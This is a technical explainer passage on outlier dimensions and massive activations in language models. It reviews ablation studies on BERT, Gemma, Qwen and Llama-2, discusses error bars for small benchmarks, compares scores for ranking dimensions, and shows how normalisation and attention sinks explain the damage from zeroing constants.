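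BERT can therefore learn these tasks almost as well with 766 dimensions as with 768. Removing the two dimensions from a model trained with all 768 does damage because of how the trained weights use them, not because the remaining 766 can't hold enough information.

Some of the recovery may be new learning, so it doesn't show that everything the outliers contributed survives elsewhere in the model. Kovaleva and colleagues point out that even a BERT with random weights can learn the GLUE tasks fairly well through fine-tuning.

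### A link with common words

Puccetti and colleagues confirmed the damage but found that its size depends heavily on the particular fine-tuned copy. Removing dimension 308 lowered the STS-B score by 32 points on average, with a standard deviation of 17, so the original study's figure of 23.4 is only a rough guide. They also found that removing some dimensions with extreme weights has little effect, so they used the name "outlier" only for dimensions whose removal is unusually harmful.

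The outlier dimensions may be related to how often words occur. With dimensions 308 and 381 removed, BERT predicted common words more often and rare words less often. The activations of these two dimensions also correlated much more strongly with each token's frequency in the training text than those of random dimensions did.

However, the correlation is not always strongest in the layers where removing the dimension does the most damage. For dimension 381, both peak in layers 4 to 6. For dimension 308, the correlation is strongest in the early layers, but removal does the most damage near the end. RoBERTa also has one outlier dimension where the two peaks match and one where they don't.

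Removing the outliers seems to damage BERT partly by disrupting its attention. In intact BERT, many attention heads put most of their weight on a few tokens, such as punctuation marks and the special markers that begin and end a text. When Puccetti and colleagues removed the outliers, this pattern vanished in the example they show. Across 1,500 text sequences, tokens with large activations in dimensions 308 and 381 tended to receive more attention in the middle layers. Puccetti and colleagues hypothesize that BERT fails without the outliers because its attention can no longer focus on the special markers.

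A correlation with frequency could have many causes, so they trained three versions of BERT-medium from the same starting weights, changing only how they prepared the text:

- The first version had a separator token after every sentence. Removing its worst outlier lowered accuracy on MNLI from 79.6% to 66.9%.
- The second had one separator for every 256 tokens, about a tenth as many. Removing its worst outlier lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 47.4%.
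- The third had a separator after every sentence, but the researchers replaced half of the occurrences of common tokens with rare ones. Removing its worst outlier lowered accuracy only from 76.8% to 74.4%.

The third result is good evidence that the outliers depend on some words being much more common than others. But replacing so many words also garbles the text, and the resulting model was worse even before the outliers were removed. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the smaller drop. The second result is harder to explain. If frequent separators were the main cause, cutting their number should have made the outlier less important, but it became more important. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with a single harmful outlier relies on it more. Each version was trained only once, so the increase could also be due to chance.

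The Adam and word-frequency explanations are compatible. Adam could cause a strong signal to settle on a single dimension, and that signal could be word frequency.

BERT's dependence on the outliers also develops during pretraining. Puccetti and colleagues took another copy of BERT-base, with outliers at dimensions 218 and 674, and fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of its pretraining. Removing dimension 218 began to hurt accuracy on MNLI after about 80,000 of the two million pretraining steps. Removing 674 alone did not hurt accuracy at that point.

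### Testing every dimension of Gemma-2 and Qwen-3

The BERT studies chose which dimensions to remove by looking at the weights, whereas Roh and colleagues zeroed every dimension in turn. They ranked the dimensions separately for each of the 57 MMLU subjects, using 50 questions per subject, then averaged the accuracy drops at each rank across subjects. Rank 1 is the dimension whose removal lowered accuracy most in a given subject, so it may be a different dimension in each.

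| Rank within the subject | Gemma-2-2B-IT: accuracy drop | Qwen-3-8B: accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.56 | 51.33 |
| 2 | 9.72 | 34.63 |
| 5 | 5.82 | 9.86 |
| 10 | 4.14 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 1.33 |

With no dimensions removed, Gemma answers 56.53% of the questions correctly and Qwen answers 73.30%. The most damaging single-dimension removal lowers Qwen's accuracy to 21.97%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemma's largest drop in abstract algebra was 26 points, or 13 fewer correct answers out of 50.

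Numerical errors probably don't cause such collapses. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, which reports collapses in models of up to 72 billion parameters, checked for overflows and undefined values at three levels of numerical precision and found none.

The drops shrink quickly down the ranking, and removing most dimensions seems to make little difference. Each of the 50 questions is worth 2 points. Gemma gets about two more questions wrong without its tenth-ranked dimension and about one more wrong without its hundredth, so some dimensions might reach these ranks by chance.

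### How large are the error bars?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the researcher could have used. For a model that gets a share $\bar s$ of *n* questions right, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n}}$$

The standard error of Gemma's accuracy on 50 questions is $\sqrt{0.565\times0.435/50}$, or 7.0 points. If the intact and ablated models had answered different sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about √2 times as large, or 9.9 points. Only drops of about 19 points or more would then be clearly distinguishable from sampling noise.

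But both models answer the same questions, so Miller recommends comparing them question by question. Only the questions whose result changes then count, as in McNemar's test. If removing a harmless dimension changes the result on an average of 0.2 questions out of 50, the standard error of the drop is $\sqrt{0.2}/50$, or 0.9 points.

Even this figure is misleading for a single dimension. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error formulas work badly with fewer than a few hundred questions, and they recommend treating each part of a larger benchmark as a separate small test. For example, when a model gets every question right, the formula gives an error of zero, as though the result were certain. The same happens here when an ablation changes none of the 50 answers, so it is better to work directly with the number of changed answers.

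Ranking the results creates a further problem, which Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied in public rankings of language models in *SOTA or Luck?*. Over many samples of tasks, the measured score of a model picked in advance averages out to its true score, but the score of whichever model ranks first is too high on average, because luck helped put it there. An ordinary error bar for a single model doesn't account for this. On 14 benchmarks, Xu and colleagues used half of the tasks to choose the winner and the other half to score it again, and its two scores differed by 2.38 points on average.

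The damage ranking for Gemma has the same weakness, since there is no second set of questions to check it on. But the ablated versions of Gemma give nearly the same answers as one another, so chance affects their comparison much less than it would affect a comparison of unrelated models.

### How much of the ranking could be chance?

Studies of compressed models show that a small disturbance can turn right answers wrong and wrong answers right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that compression often causes many changes of both kinds, in similar numbers, so total accuracy barely changes. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in half of those they differed on more than 7% of the questions.

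Suppose that removing a harmless dimension also causes gains and losses at random, only far fewer of them. Let the number of lost answers in 50 follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, with a mean of 0.1. Let the number of gained answers do the same. The most likely way for the model to end up two answers worse off is to lose two and gain none, which has a probability of

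$$\frac{0.1^2}{2}\,e^{-0.1}\times e^{-0.1}\approx 0.0041$$

Adding the rarer ways to lose two or more answers brings this to 0.0042. Among 2,304 harmless dimensions, about ten would then cost the model at least two answers, or 4 points, in each subject. In just over a quarter of the subjects, at least one would cost it three answers, or 6 points. If one ranks these dimensions and averages over subjects, as Roh and colleagues did, the results compare as follows:

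| Rank | Actual drop in Gemma | Drop by chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.56 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 9.72 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 5.82 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 4.14 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 2.0 |

Chance could produce nearly all of the drop at rank 100 and most of the drop at rank 10, but far less than the full drop at ranks 1 and 2.

The only support for the mean of 0.1 is that it roughly fits the lower ranks, so the close match at rank 100 is not evidence that the model is right. No other mean seems to fit the whole ranking. For chance to produce a drop of 14.56 points at rank 1, each ablation would have to lose about 1.5 answers on average, even if it never gained any. The drop at rank 100 would then be about 8 points, more than three times the actual figure.

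Gains provide another check. If gains and losses were equally common, about 200 dimensions in each subject would improve Gemma's score by at least one answer, and about 200 would lower it by at least one. Roh and colleagues report average drops of 2 points or more at 180 ranks, but average gains of 2 points or more at only 38. (Their counts add up to 2,274 dimensions instead of 2,304, so the breakdown is slightly incomplete.)

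This lopsidedness doesn't necessarily mean that all 180 dimensions matter. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* points out that any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer that changes at random has only a one in three chance of becoming right. For a model with Gemma's accuracy, random changes would cause about 3.9 times as many losses as gains. If we therefore lower the mean number of gains from 0.1 to 0.026, removing a dimension would improve the score for about 54 dimensions, which is much closer to 38. The number whose removal would lower the score by two or more answers hardly changes, and is now between ten and eleven. In practice, though, compressed models show nearly equal gains and losses, so real changes don't always follow this rule.

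The assumption that the changes are independent is less well supported. The average drop is above zero at 1,364 ranks, so in at least one subject, there must be at least 1,364 dimensions whose individual removal lowered Gemma's score. This could happen if Gemma only barely favors the correct answer to a question, because nearly any disturbance might then switch it to a wrong one. One such question can add only 2 points to a drop, so it would affect the middle of the ranking more than the top.

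### Drops without the benefit of hindsight

One can also avoid the problem by choosing the dimensions without looking at the questions used to measure the damage. Roh and colleagues did this when they ranked dimensions by the size of their activations on the other 50 questions (the magnitude score). Removing the top-ranked dimension lowered Gemma's accuracy by 11.40 points.

Leaving aside sampling error in both averages, the true average drop for Gemma from removing the most harmful dimension in each subject lies between 11.40 and 14.56 points. It should be at least 11.40, the average for the dimension with the largest activations, because the most harmful dimension must do at least as much damage as that one. The reported 14.56 should be too high, because picking the largest of many noisy drops tends to exaggerate the effect. Luck may have added up to about 3 points to the reported figure,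 but most of the damage is real.

The range is much narrower for Qwen. Removing the dimension with the second-largest activations causes a drop of 49.91 points, almost as much as the 51.33-point drop from removing the dimension ranked most damaging.

Qwen probably also has more dimensions with a measurable effect than Gemma does. Removing its 100th most damaging dimension loses only two-thirds of an answer on average, so in a typical subject only about 100 of its 4,096 dimensions lose it an answer when removed. That is about 0.025 lost answers per ablation, a quarter of the rate that fits Gemma. At that rate, chance would produce only about one dimension per subject whose removal loses two answers, but removing Qwen's tenth most damaging dimension loses slightly more than two. Unless the rate varies greatly between subjects, around ten dimensions in each subject probably affect Qwen's answers,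 though eight of them matter far less than the top two.

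## Does a large activation show that a dimension matters?

The evidence suggests that a large activation is a good reason to test a dimension, but not enough to show that the model needs it. Roh and colleagues used activation size to find dimensions that Gemma and Qwen depend on, but an earlier study of four smaller models found that removing some dimensions with enormous activations made almost no difference. Checking size first is still useful because recording activations takes much less compute than removing dimensions one at a time.

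### Dimensions that dominate similarity

Researchers often compare the vectors of two tokens by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much of it comes from each dimension. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so the average contribution of dimension *i* over *n* pairs of tokens is

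$$\text{CC}_i=\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)}\frac{x_i\,y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

A dimension's share is this value divided by the total for all dimensions. The study tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet on 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text. Each model has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, so an equal share would be 0.13%.

In XLNet, a single dimension accounts for 99.0% of the average similarity at layer 10, 99.6% at layer 11 and 97.3% at layer 12. In the last layer of the other models, the largest share from a single dimension is 76.3% in GPT-2, 68.6% in BERT and 66.3% in RoBERTa.

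Dimension 667 is responsible in XLNet's last layer. Its activation averages 180, while the others average close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If two tokens both have an activation of 180 in this dimension, it adds 180 × 180 = 32,400 to the numerator. The other 767 dimensions would together add only about 455, even if they all held 0.77 in both vectors.

Timkey and van Schijndel then zeroed each dimension in turn and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed:

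$$I_i=\frac1n\sum_{s} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(s)\,\|\,P(s\mid h_i=0)\big)$$

$P(s)$ is the intact model's set of probabilities for input *s*, and $P(s\mid h_i=0)$ is the set it gives with dimension *i* zeroed at one layer. The results are averages over 10,000 predictions per model. In XLNet and GPT-2, removing the dimensions that dominate similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's effect on similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

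The other dimensions also seem to hold much of what the models represent about word meaning. When the researchers rescaled every dimension to have the same mean and standard deviation, the similarities matched human judgements more closely in almost every layer.

The charts may make the mismatch look larger than it is, because they show each dimension's effect as a share of the total for all 768. A dimension with ten times the average effect would take up only 1.3% of the chart. The authors acknowledge that removing a "rogue" dimension (their name for one that dominates similarity) often changes the predictions more than removing another dimension does.

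### Why the choice of layer matters

Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed dimensions one layer at a time, and only in the last four layers. By then, earlier layers have already used the dimension. Kovaleva and colleagues did far more damage to BERT by disabling its outliers in many layers than in just the last, and they also harmed XLNet by disabling two dimensions. Dimension 667 may not be one of those two, but these results suggest that a model can depend on an outlier in its earlier layers and hardly need it in the last ones.

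After XLNet's last layer, a dimension can affect the prediction only through the final matrix. Dimension *j* adds $W_{vj}h_j$ to the score of vocabulary entry *v*, where $W_{vj}$ is the matrix's weight for that entry and dimension, and $h_j$ is the dimension's activation. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If dimension 667 had a weight of 0.1 for every entry, it would add 18 to every score, and removing it would leave the probabilities unchanged. Removing it would also make little difference if all its weights were close to zero.

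However, removing outliers in the last layer can do more harm. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for dimensions whose median activation was among the most extreme 1% of all activations in that layer. They zeroed all these dimensions at once, in the last layer only, and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly in 50,000 Wikipedia extracts. In the table, "average size" is how many standard deviations the outliers are above the mean absolute activation.

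| Model | Outlier dimensions | Average size | Intact accuracy (%) | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 4 | 29.1 | 42.7 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 17.2 | 48.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 11.9 | 49.2 | 7.4 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 10.8 | 52.1 | 11.1 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 9.8 | 43.0 | 8.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 9.6 | 46.6 | 4.7 |
| Stable LM-12B | 23 | 9.2 | 49.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 8.8 | 49.9 | 17.7 |

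Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. But the two models with the most extreme outliers, OPT and Gemma, lost the least accuracy when their outliers were removed. Having the fewest outliers does not fully explain this, because they also lost the least per dimension removed. OPT lost 0.05 points per dimension and Gemma lost 0.07, compared with 0.17 to 0.83 in the other six models.

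Macocco and colleagues found a likely reason in the final matrix. In most of the models, the outliers raise the scores of common tokens such as "the". Pythia's 36 outliers contribute about as much to these scores as its other 5,084 dimensions combined. In OPT, each outlier's activation is huge, but the outliers' contributions to the score of the token they most favour nearly cancel out.

### The same kind of outlier can be vital or harmless

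Massive activations vary in the same way. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, defined these as activations above 100 in magnitude and at least 1,000 times the median. They zeroed the activations at the layer where they first appear, which removes the extreme values on a few tokens rather than a whole dimension. The table gives perplexity on WikiText.

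| Model | Intact | Massive activations zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,440.82 |

Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 degrades badly while the smaller and larger versions are nearly unaffected. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would degrade. They saw a weak tendency for the damage to be worse when the massive activations appear abruptly in the first few layers, stay level and then vanish abruptly near the end, but Gemma-7B is an exception.

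These results show that zeroing a model's largest activations sometimes does little harm.

### Evidence that size is a useful guide

Removing the largest activations usually lowers accuracy more than removing random ones. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in three small models in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. When they zeroed the four largest activations in a GPT model trained on Shakespeare, its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 26.0%, whereas zeroing four random ones left it at 63.7%. In Pythia-160M, zeroing the six largest lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, and zeroing six random ones lowered it to 40.6%. The comparison doesn't control for the size of the change, so it gives a reason to test large activations but doesn't explain why removing them lowers accuracy.

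Roh and colleagues make the most direct case for size, because they compared their magnitude score with the results of removing every dimension. The score of dimension *j* is

$$s_j=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}h^{n}_{l,t,j}\right|\right)$$

where $h^{n}_{l,t,j}$ is the dimension's activation at layer *l* on token *t* of prompt *n*. There are three averages:

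1. Within each prompt, average the activation over all *T* tokens, keeping the signs, and then drop the sign of the result.
2. Average these sizes over the *N* prompts about the subject.
3. Average the results over the *L* layers.

If a dimension averages 6 over the tokens of one prompt and −2 over those of another, its score at that layer is (6 + 2)/2 = 4. The score uses the absolute value of each prompt's average, so positive and negative values can cancel within a prompt but not between prompts.

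For each subject, they took the 100 highest-scoring dimensions and measured recall, the proportion of the most damaging dimensions that were among them. Choosing 100 of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions at random would give a recall of about 4.3%.

| Most damaging dimensions considered | Recall |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 94.91% |
| Top 10 | 89.39% |
| Top 15 | 82.69% |
| Top 20 | 78.88% |

(The paper does not name the model for these figures, but they appear to be for Gemma.)

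This is far better than chance, but the test is slightly generous because it leaves out dimensions that tie at the cutoff. Roh and colleagues say this makes the set slightly smaller. Drops come in steps of 2 points, so ties are probably common, and the tied dimensions are the ones whose positions are least certain.

The high recall also complicates the earlier estimate that most of the drop at rank 10 in Gemma could be due to chance. That estimate assumed that all harmless dimensions are equally likely to change an answer when removed. If that were true, only about 4% of the dimensions that reached the top 20 by chance would also be among the 100 largest, and recall would be much lower. Either more of these dimensions matter than the estimate implied, or removing a large dimension causes more random changes because it disturbs the model more.

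### A shortlist, not a ranking

High recall doesn't mean that most of the 100 dimensions matter. At most ten of them can be among the ten most damaging, so at least 90 are not. Roh and colleagues call all 100 "domain-critical", but removing them one at a time shows how quickly the effect shrinks:

| Rank by magnitude score | Gemma-2-2B-IT: accuracy drop | Qwen-3-8B: accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.40 | 37.55 |
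| 2 | 5.23 | 49.91 |
| 5 | 3.37 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 3.37 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

In Gemma, the drops get smaller down the ranking. In Qwen, removing the second-largest dimension lowers accuracy more than removing the largest. Removing the fifth-largest lowers the number of correct answers out of 50 by less than 0.1, whereas removing the dimension with the fifth-greatest effect lowers it by almost five. The score identifies the two dimensions that matter most to Qwen, but its order is a poor guide to how much the others matter.

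(There is also a small inconsistency in the Qwen figures. The drops for the two largest dimensions add up to 87.46 points, while those for the two most damaging add up to 85.96. This would be impossible if both experiments used the same questions and settings, so something must have differed between them.)

It is sensible to use the score to shortlist dimensions, then test each one by removing it. With 100 dimensions per subject, Gemma would have to answer 285,000 prompts instead of 6.6 million, which would take about 48 minutes instead of 18 hours at 100 prompts per second. The shortlist would still miss about one of the ten dimensions whose removal does the most damage, and a larger share of those that do less.

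### What produces a high score

The score averages over tokens before taking the absolute value, so a dimension whose positive and negative values cancel ranks low. A dimension that is always 5 scores 5, while one that alternates between +20 and −20 scores 0, even though it is four times as large in magnitude on every token and could carry information about each one.

Zero ablation also removes a constant value, whereas mean ablation would leave this dimension unchanged. The recall figures come from zero ablation and might be lower for mean ablation.

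Some of Gemma's highest-ranked dimensions do look like constants. Dimension 1393 has the second-highest score in high school biology. On a question about cellular respiration, its average over the layers is 40.6 on the first token and negative on every other token. All but ten tokens have an average below −30.4. The score is high because the dimension stays well below zero almost everywhere.

A single token can also determine a dimension's rank. Dimension 535 ranks sixth in biology. On the same question, it averages 932 across the layers on the marker that begins every prompt, but no more than about 15 on any other token. In a 100-token prompt, that marker alone would contribute at least 932/100 = 9.3 to the score. The dimension ranked 50th in biology scores only 2.95, so dimension 535 would make the top 50 even if it were zero on every other token.

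The first token's value can't carry any information about biology either. Gemma processes tokens from left to right, so nothing later in the prompt can affect the first token's vector. The value is 932.1 in all four example prompts, two about biology and two about mathematics.

Dimension 334, however, would still rank first without the first token. It averages about 2,044 on that token, which would add about 20 to its score in a 100-token prompt. Its full score is 115. Repeating the ranking without the first token would show how many of the other dimensions keep their places.

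The effect of excluding the first token depends on the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured how much of the variance in a middle layer's activations lies along the direction in which they vary most. Excluding the first token reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Variance and frequency

Other measures of salience can rank the same dimensions in a completely different order. For example, in a 100-token prompt, dimension A might always be 5, B might alternate between +20 and −20, and C might be 932 on the first token and zero on the rest.

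| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude score (average, then absolute value) | 5 | 0 | 9.3 |
| Average absolute value | 5 | 20 | 9.3 |
| Root mean square | 5 | 20 | 93.2 |
| Variance | 0 | 400 | 8,599 |
| Share of tokens above 15 in size | 0% | 100% | 1% |

Variance doesn't depend on a dimension's average value, so it can't identify a dimension that the model needs because of its usual value. It is also very sensitive to a few extreme tokens. Delisle and Tan show how misleading variance can be with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of directions at a time. The autoencoders they trained on Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the variance, but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. When one direction holds 99.9% of the variance, an autoencoder can reproduce 99.9% of the total while rebuilding little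 else. Their result concerns directions rather than dimensions, but ranking dimensions by variance has the same weakness.

Counting how often a dimension has an extreme value limits the influence of a few huge values. Roh and colleagues counted a dimension as active on a question if its value was more than three standard deviations from the mean. Dimensions 682 and 1261 were active more often in high school biology than in high school mathematics, while dimensions 987 and 1046 were active more often in mathematics. Each difference was more than 30 percentage points.

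A large activation on questions about a subject shows that a dimension responds to the subject, not that the model needs it to answer the questions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) selected sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 that were strongly active for one particular name, in a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Removing the top five together reduced the right name's average lead over the wrong one from 3.71 to 3.47, and accuracy from 100% to 98.4%. The features contributed to the answer, but the model nearly always answered correctly without them.

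Macocco and colleagues selected dimensions with extreme medians. Such dimensions must be extreme on at least half of the inputs, so this method also selects for frequency. Removing them caused large losses in six of the eight models, so frequency, like size, seems to be a useful but fallible guide to whether a dimension matters.

### Gradients and weights

None of these measures accounts for how the model uses an activation. The gradient shortcut does, because it multiplies the activation by its gradient to give a first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing it. If the model doesn't use an activation, the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero however large the activation is.

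The estimate is based on a constant rate of change, so normalisation can make it badly wrong for outliers. In the earlier RMSNorm example of (2, −1, 40), the estimated effect of reducing the third number to zero is to raise the first output from 0.09 to 0.17, but the output actually rises to 1.55. While the third number is large, reducing it slightly makes little difference to the divisor, and most of the change comes as it approaches zero. A gradient-based ranking could therefore underestimate the dimensions whose removal does the most damage.

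Another option is to multiply the size of an activation by the weights applied to it, as *LLM-BIP* (2024) does for neurons inside the MLP. This would give a low score to a large activation with tiny weights. But because the method uses the absolute values of both, it can't detect contributions that cancel out, as they do in OPT-13B.

### What pruning can tell us

Engineers face a similar problem when they prune a model, which means permanently deleting parts of it to make it smaller and faster. They score the residual-stream dimensions, which they often call "embedding channels" or "hidden channels", and delete the ones with the lowest scores.

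*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) ranks dimensions by their activations after LayerNorm, using 1,024 samples of text, because computing gradients for a large model takes too much memory and computing power. *P² Law* (2024) uses a similar score:

$$\text{score}_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\text{LN}(h^{n}_{t})_i\right|\right)$$

Here LN is the normalisation step. This score takes the absolute value before averaging over tokens, so the dimension that alternates between +20 and −20 would rank above the one that stays at 5. Measuring after normalisation includes the gain, so the score reflects how much of the dimension reaches the next sublayer. It also limits the first token's influence, because that token's massive activations increase its own divisor. *Pangu Light* (2025) also measures activations at the normalisation steps but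 combines them as a root of summed squares, which gives more weight to large values.

Researchers still use gradients where computing them is practical. To shrink a model that recommends products, *Boosting Parameter Efficiency in LLM-Based Recommendation through Sophisticated Pruning* (2025) multiplies each weight in the embedding table by its gradient and keeps the dimensions with the highest totals. This score doesn't directly measure what later layers write to a dimension.

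Recent comparisons of pruning scores disagree about whether gradients help. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) pruned channels in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token. The choice of score made a large difference on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems:

| Score used to choose channels | GSM8K result after pruning |
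|---|---|
| Activation | 58.2 |
| Gradient | 51.7 |
| Activation × gradient | 46.3 |
| Weight × gradient | 41.5 |
| Weight × activation | 33.7 |
| Weight | 25.9 |

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the five scores other than weight alone gave results between 38.2 and 40.0, so the choice among those five made little difference.

*MWOP* (2026) reports a different pattern for a model that handles both images and text. When many of the model's MLP channels for text were removed, the gradient-based score did clearly better on three tests but did not always lead on a fourth. Neither comparison clearly concerns residual-stream dimensions, so both are only indirect evidence about how to rank those dimensions.

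The best ranking may also depend on how success is measured. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) found that ranking whole layers by their effect on prediction loss did not produce the pruned models that were most accurate on practical tasks.

Pruning also tests the bottom of the ranking, where a score has to identify the dimensions that are safe to delete. A score can do this well and still put the most important dimensions in the wrong order. In Qwen-3-8B, for example, any score that ranks the five largest dimensions near the top would keep all of them, so the pruned model's performance would not show that the fifth hardly matters.

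## Does removal erase information or disturb a constant the model relies on?

Zeroing a dimension can lower a model's accuracy either by erasing information about the question or by removing a constant value that later layers depend on. The accuracy drop looks the same either way, but only a loss of information would show that the dimension holds knowledge of biology or law. The clearest evidence that models depend on constants comes from massive activations, the extreme values that many models produce on the first token.

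### A few huge values that barely change

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at each layer of Llama-2-7B, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median of all the activations is 0.2. The massive activations occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. The model's outlier features, which are large on many tokens, are in other dimensions. In Llama-2-13B, massive activations occur only on the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur on words such as "and" and "of".

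In Llama-2-7B, massive activations appear suddenly at layer 2, stay about the same size until layer 30, and then shrink. They hardly depend on the text. Across 100 text sequences, the largest averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0. In Llama-2-13B, the largest averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, about 1% of its magnitude.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the first token has massive activations because every later token can see it, which makes it a convenient place to keep something the whole text needs. They suggest that full stops have them because full stops carry little meaning, so the model loses little by overwriting what is stored there. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) found in *House of Cards* that in Mistral-7B, the first full stop has massive activations only if the text lacks the special marker that normally opens it. If the marker is present, it has them instead.

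### Zero against mean

Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations only at the layer where they first appear, using either zero or their averages over 100 sequences, then ran the rest of the model normally. The first three columns of results show perplexity on Wikipedia articles, web pages and books, and the last shows average accuracy on five tests of reading, common sense and science.

| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
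|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Intact | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Llama-2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama-2-7B | Set to the mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| Llama-2-13B | Intact | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Llama-2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| Llama-2-13B | Set to the mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these five tests, so zeroing a few activations left both models with no measurable ability on them. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm.

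Mean ablation removes the variation between texts, which is the only part of the value that can carry information about the input. The Llama-2 models work equally well without this variation but collapse when zero ablation also removes the constant part. They therefore need the value, even though it carries almost no information about the input. Sun and colleagues compare it to the bias *b* in $y = Wx + b$, which the model learns in training and then adds to $Wx$ for every input.

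The argument has a small gap in Llama-2-7B, because some information could survive in the position of the replacement values. These values stay on the tokens that had massive activations, including the first full stop, whose position depends on the text. This can't explain the result in Llama-2-13B, where massive activations occur only on the first token.

### Deleting one number changes all the others

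Normalisation is one reason that zeroing a constant does so much damage. Take the vector (100, 1, 1, 1) with all gains at 1. Its root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{100^2+1^2+1^2+1^2}{4}}\approx 50.0$$

so RMSNorm turns each 1 into about 0.02. If we replace the 100 with zero, the root mean square falls to $\sqrt{3/4}\approx 0.87$, and each 1 becomes about 1.15. The three numbers that nobody touched are now about 58 times larger. If we instead replace the 100 with an average of 98, each 1 becomes 0.0204, a change of only 2%.

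More generally, if dimension *j* accounts for a share *s* of the vector's sum of squares, deleting it multiplies every other normalised value by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-s}}$$

The factor is only 1.4 when *s* is 50%, but 10 when *s* is 99%. In Llama-2-7B, the two largest activations average about 2,557 and −1,507. If the other 4,094 values on that token had a typical size of 0.5, zeroing these two would make the others about 93 times larger after normalisation. Sun and colleagues found that the normalised vector of such a token normally has just two values that stand out from zero. After zeroing, the next sublayer receives much larger values in thousands of dimensions where the values were always close to zero during training.

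However, normalisation treats each token separately, so at first this affects only the token that lost its massive activations. The first token holds no information about the rest of the text, so the damage must somehow reach the other tokens.

### Attention sinks

Disturbing a constant at one token probably affects other tokens through attention. Each attention head scores the tokens it can attend to, and softmax turns the scores into weights. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of this weight regardless of its content. Sun and colleagues found that, once massive activations appear, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. Those tokens tend to get slightly positive scores, while many of the other scores are negative.

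Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 1 and each of 99 other tokens a score of −5. The first token gets

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+99e^{-5}}\approx 80\%$$

of the weight, leaving 20% for the others. If zeroing its massive activations lowers its score to −5, it gets only 1%, and the others get 99%. The head now draws about five times as much from the other tokens as it did before. If this happens in many heads and layers, it could easily wreck the model. The same thing may have happened in BERT, where Puccetti and colleagues saw attention to the special markers vanish when they removed the outlier dimensions.

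The sink also adds something of its own. Sun and colleagues split each head's output into the part that comes from the sink tokens and the part that comes from the rest:

$$\sum_{i\in C}p_i v_i+\sum_{i\notin C}p_i v_i$$

Here *C* is the set of sink tokens, $p_i$ is the weight on token *i*, and $v_i$ is the vector the head copies from that token. The first sum was nearly identical for every attending token and similar across texts, so it acts as another constant.

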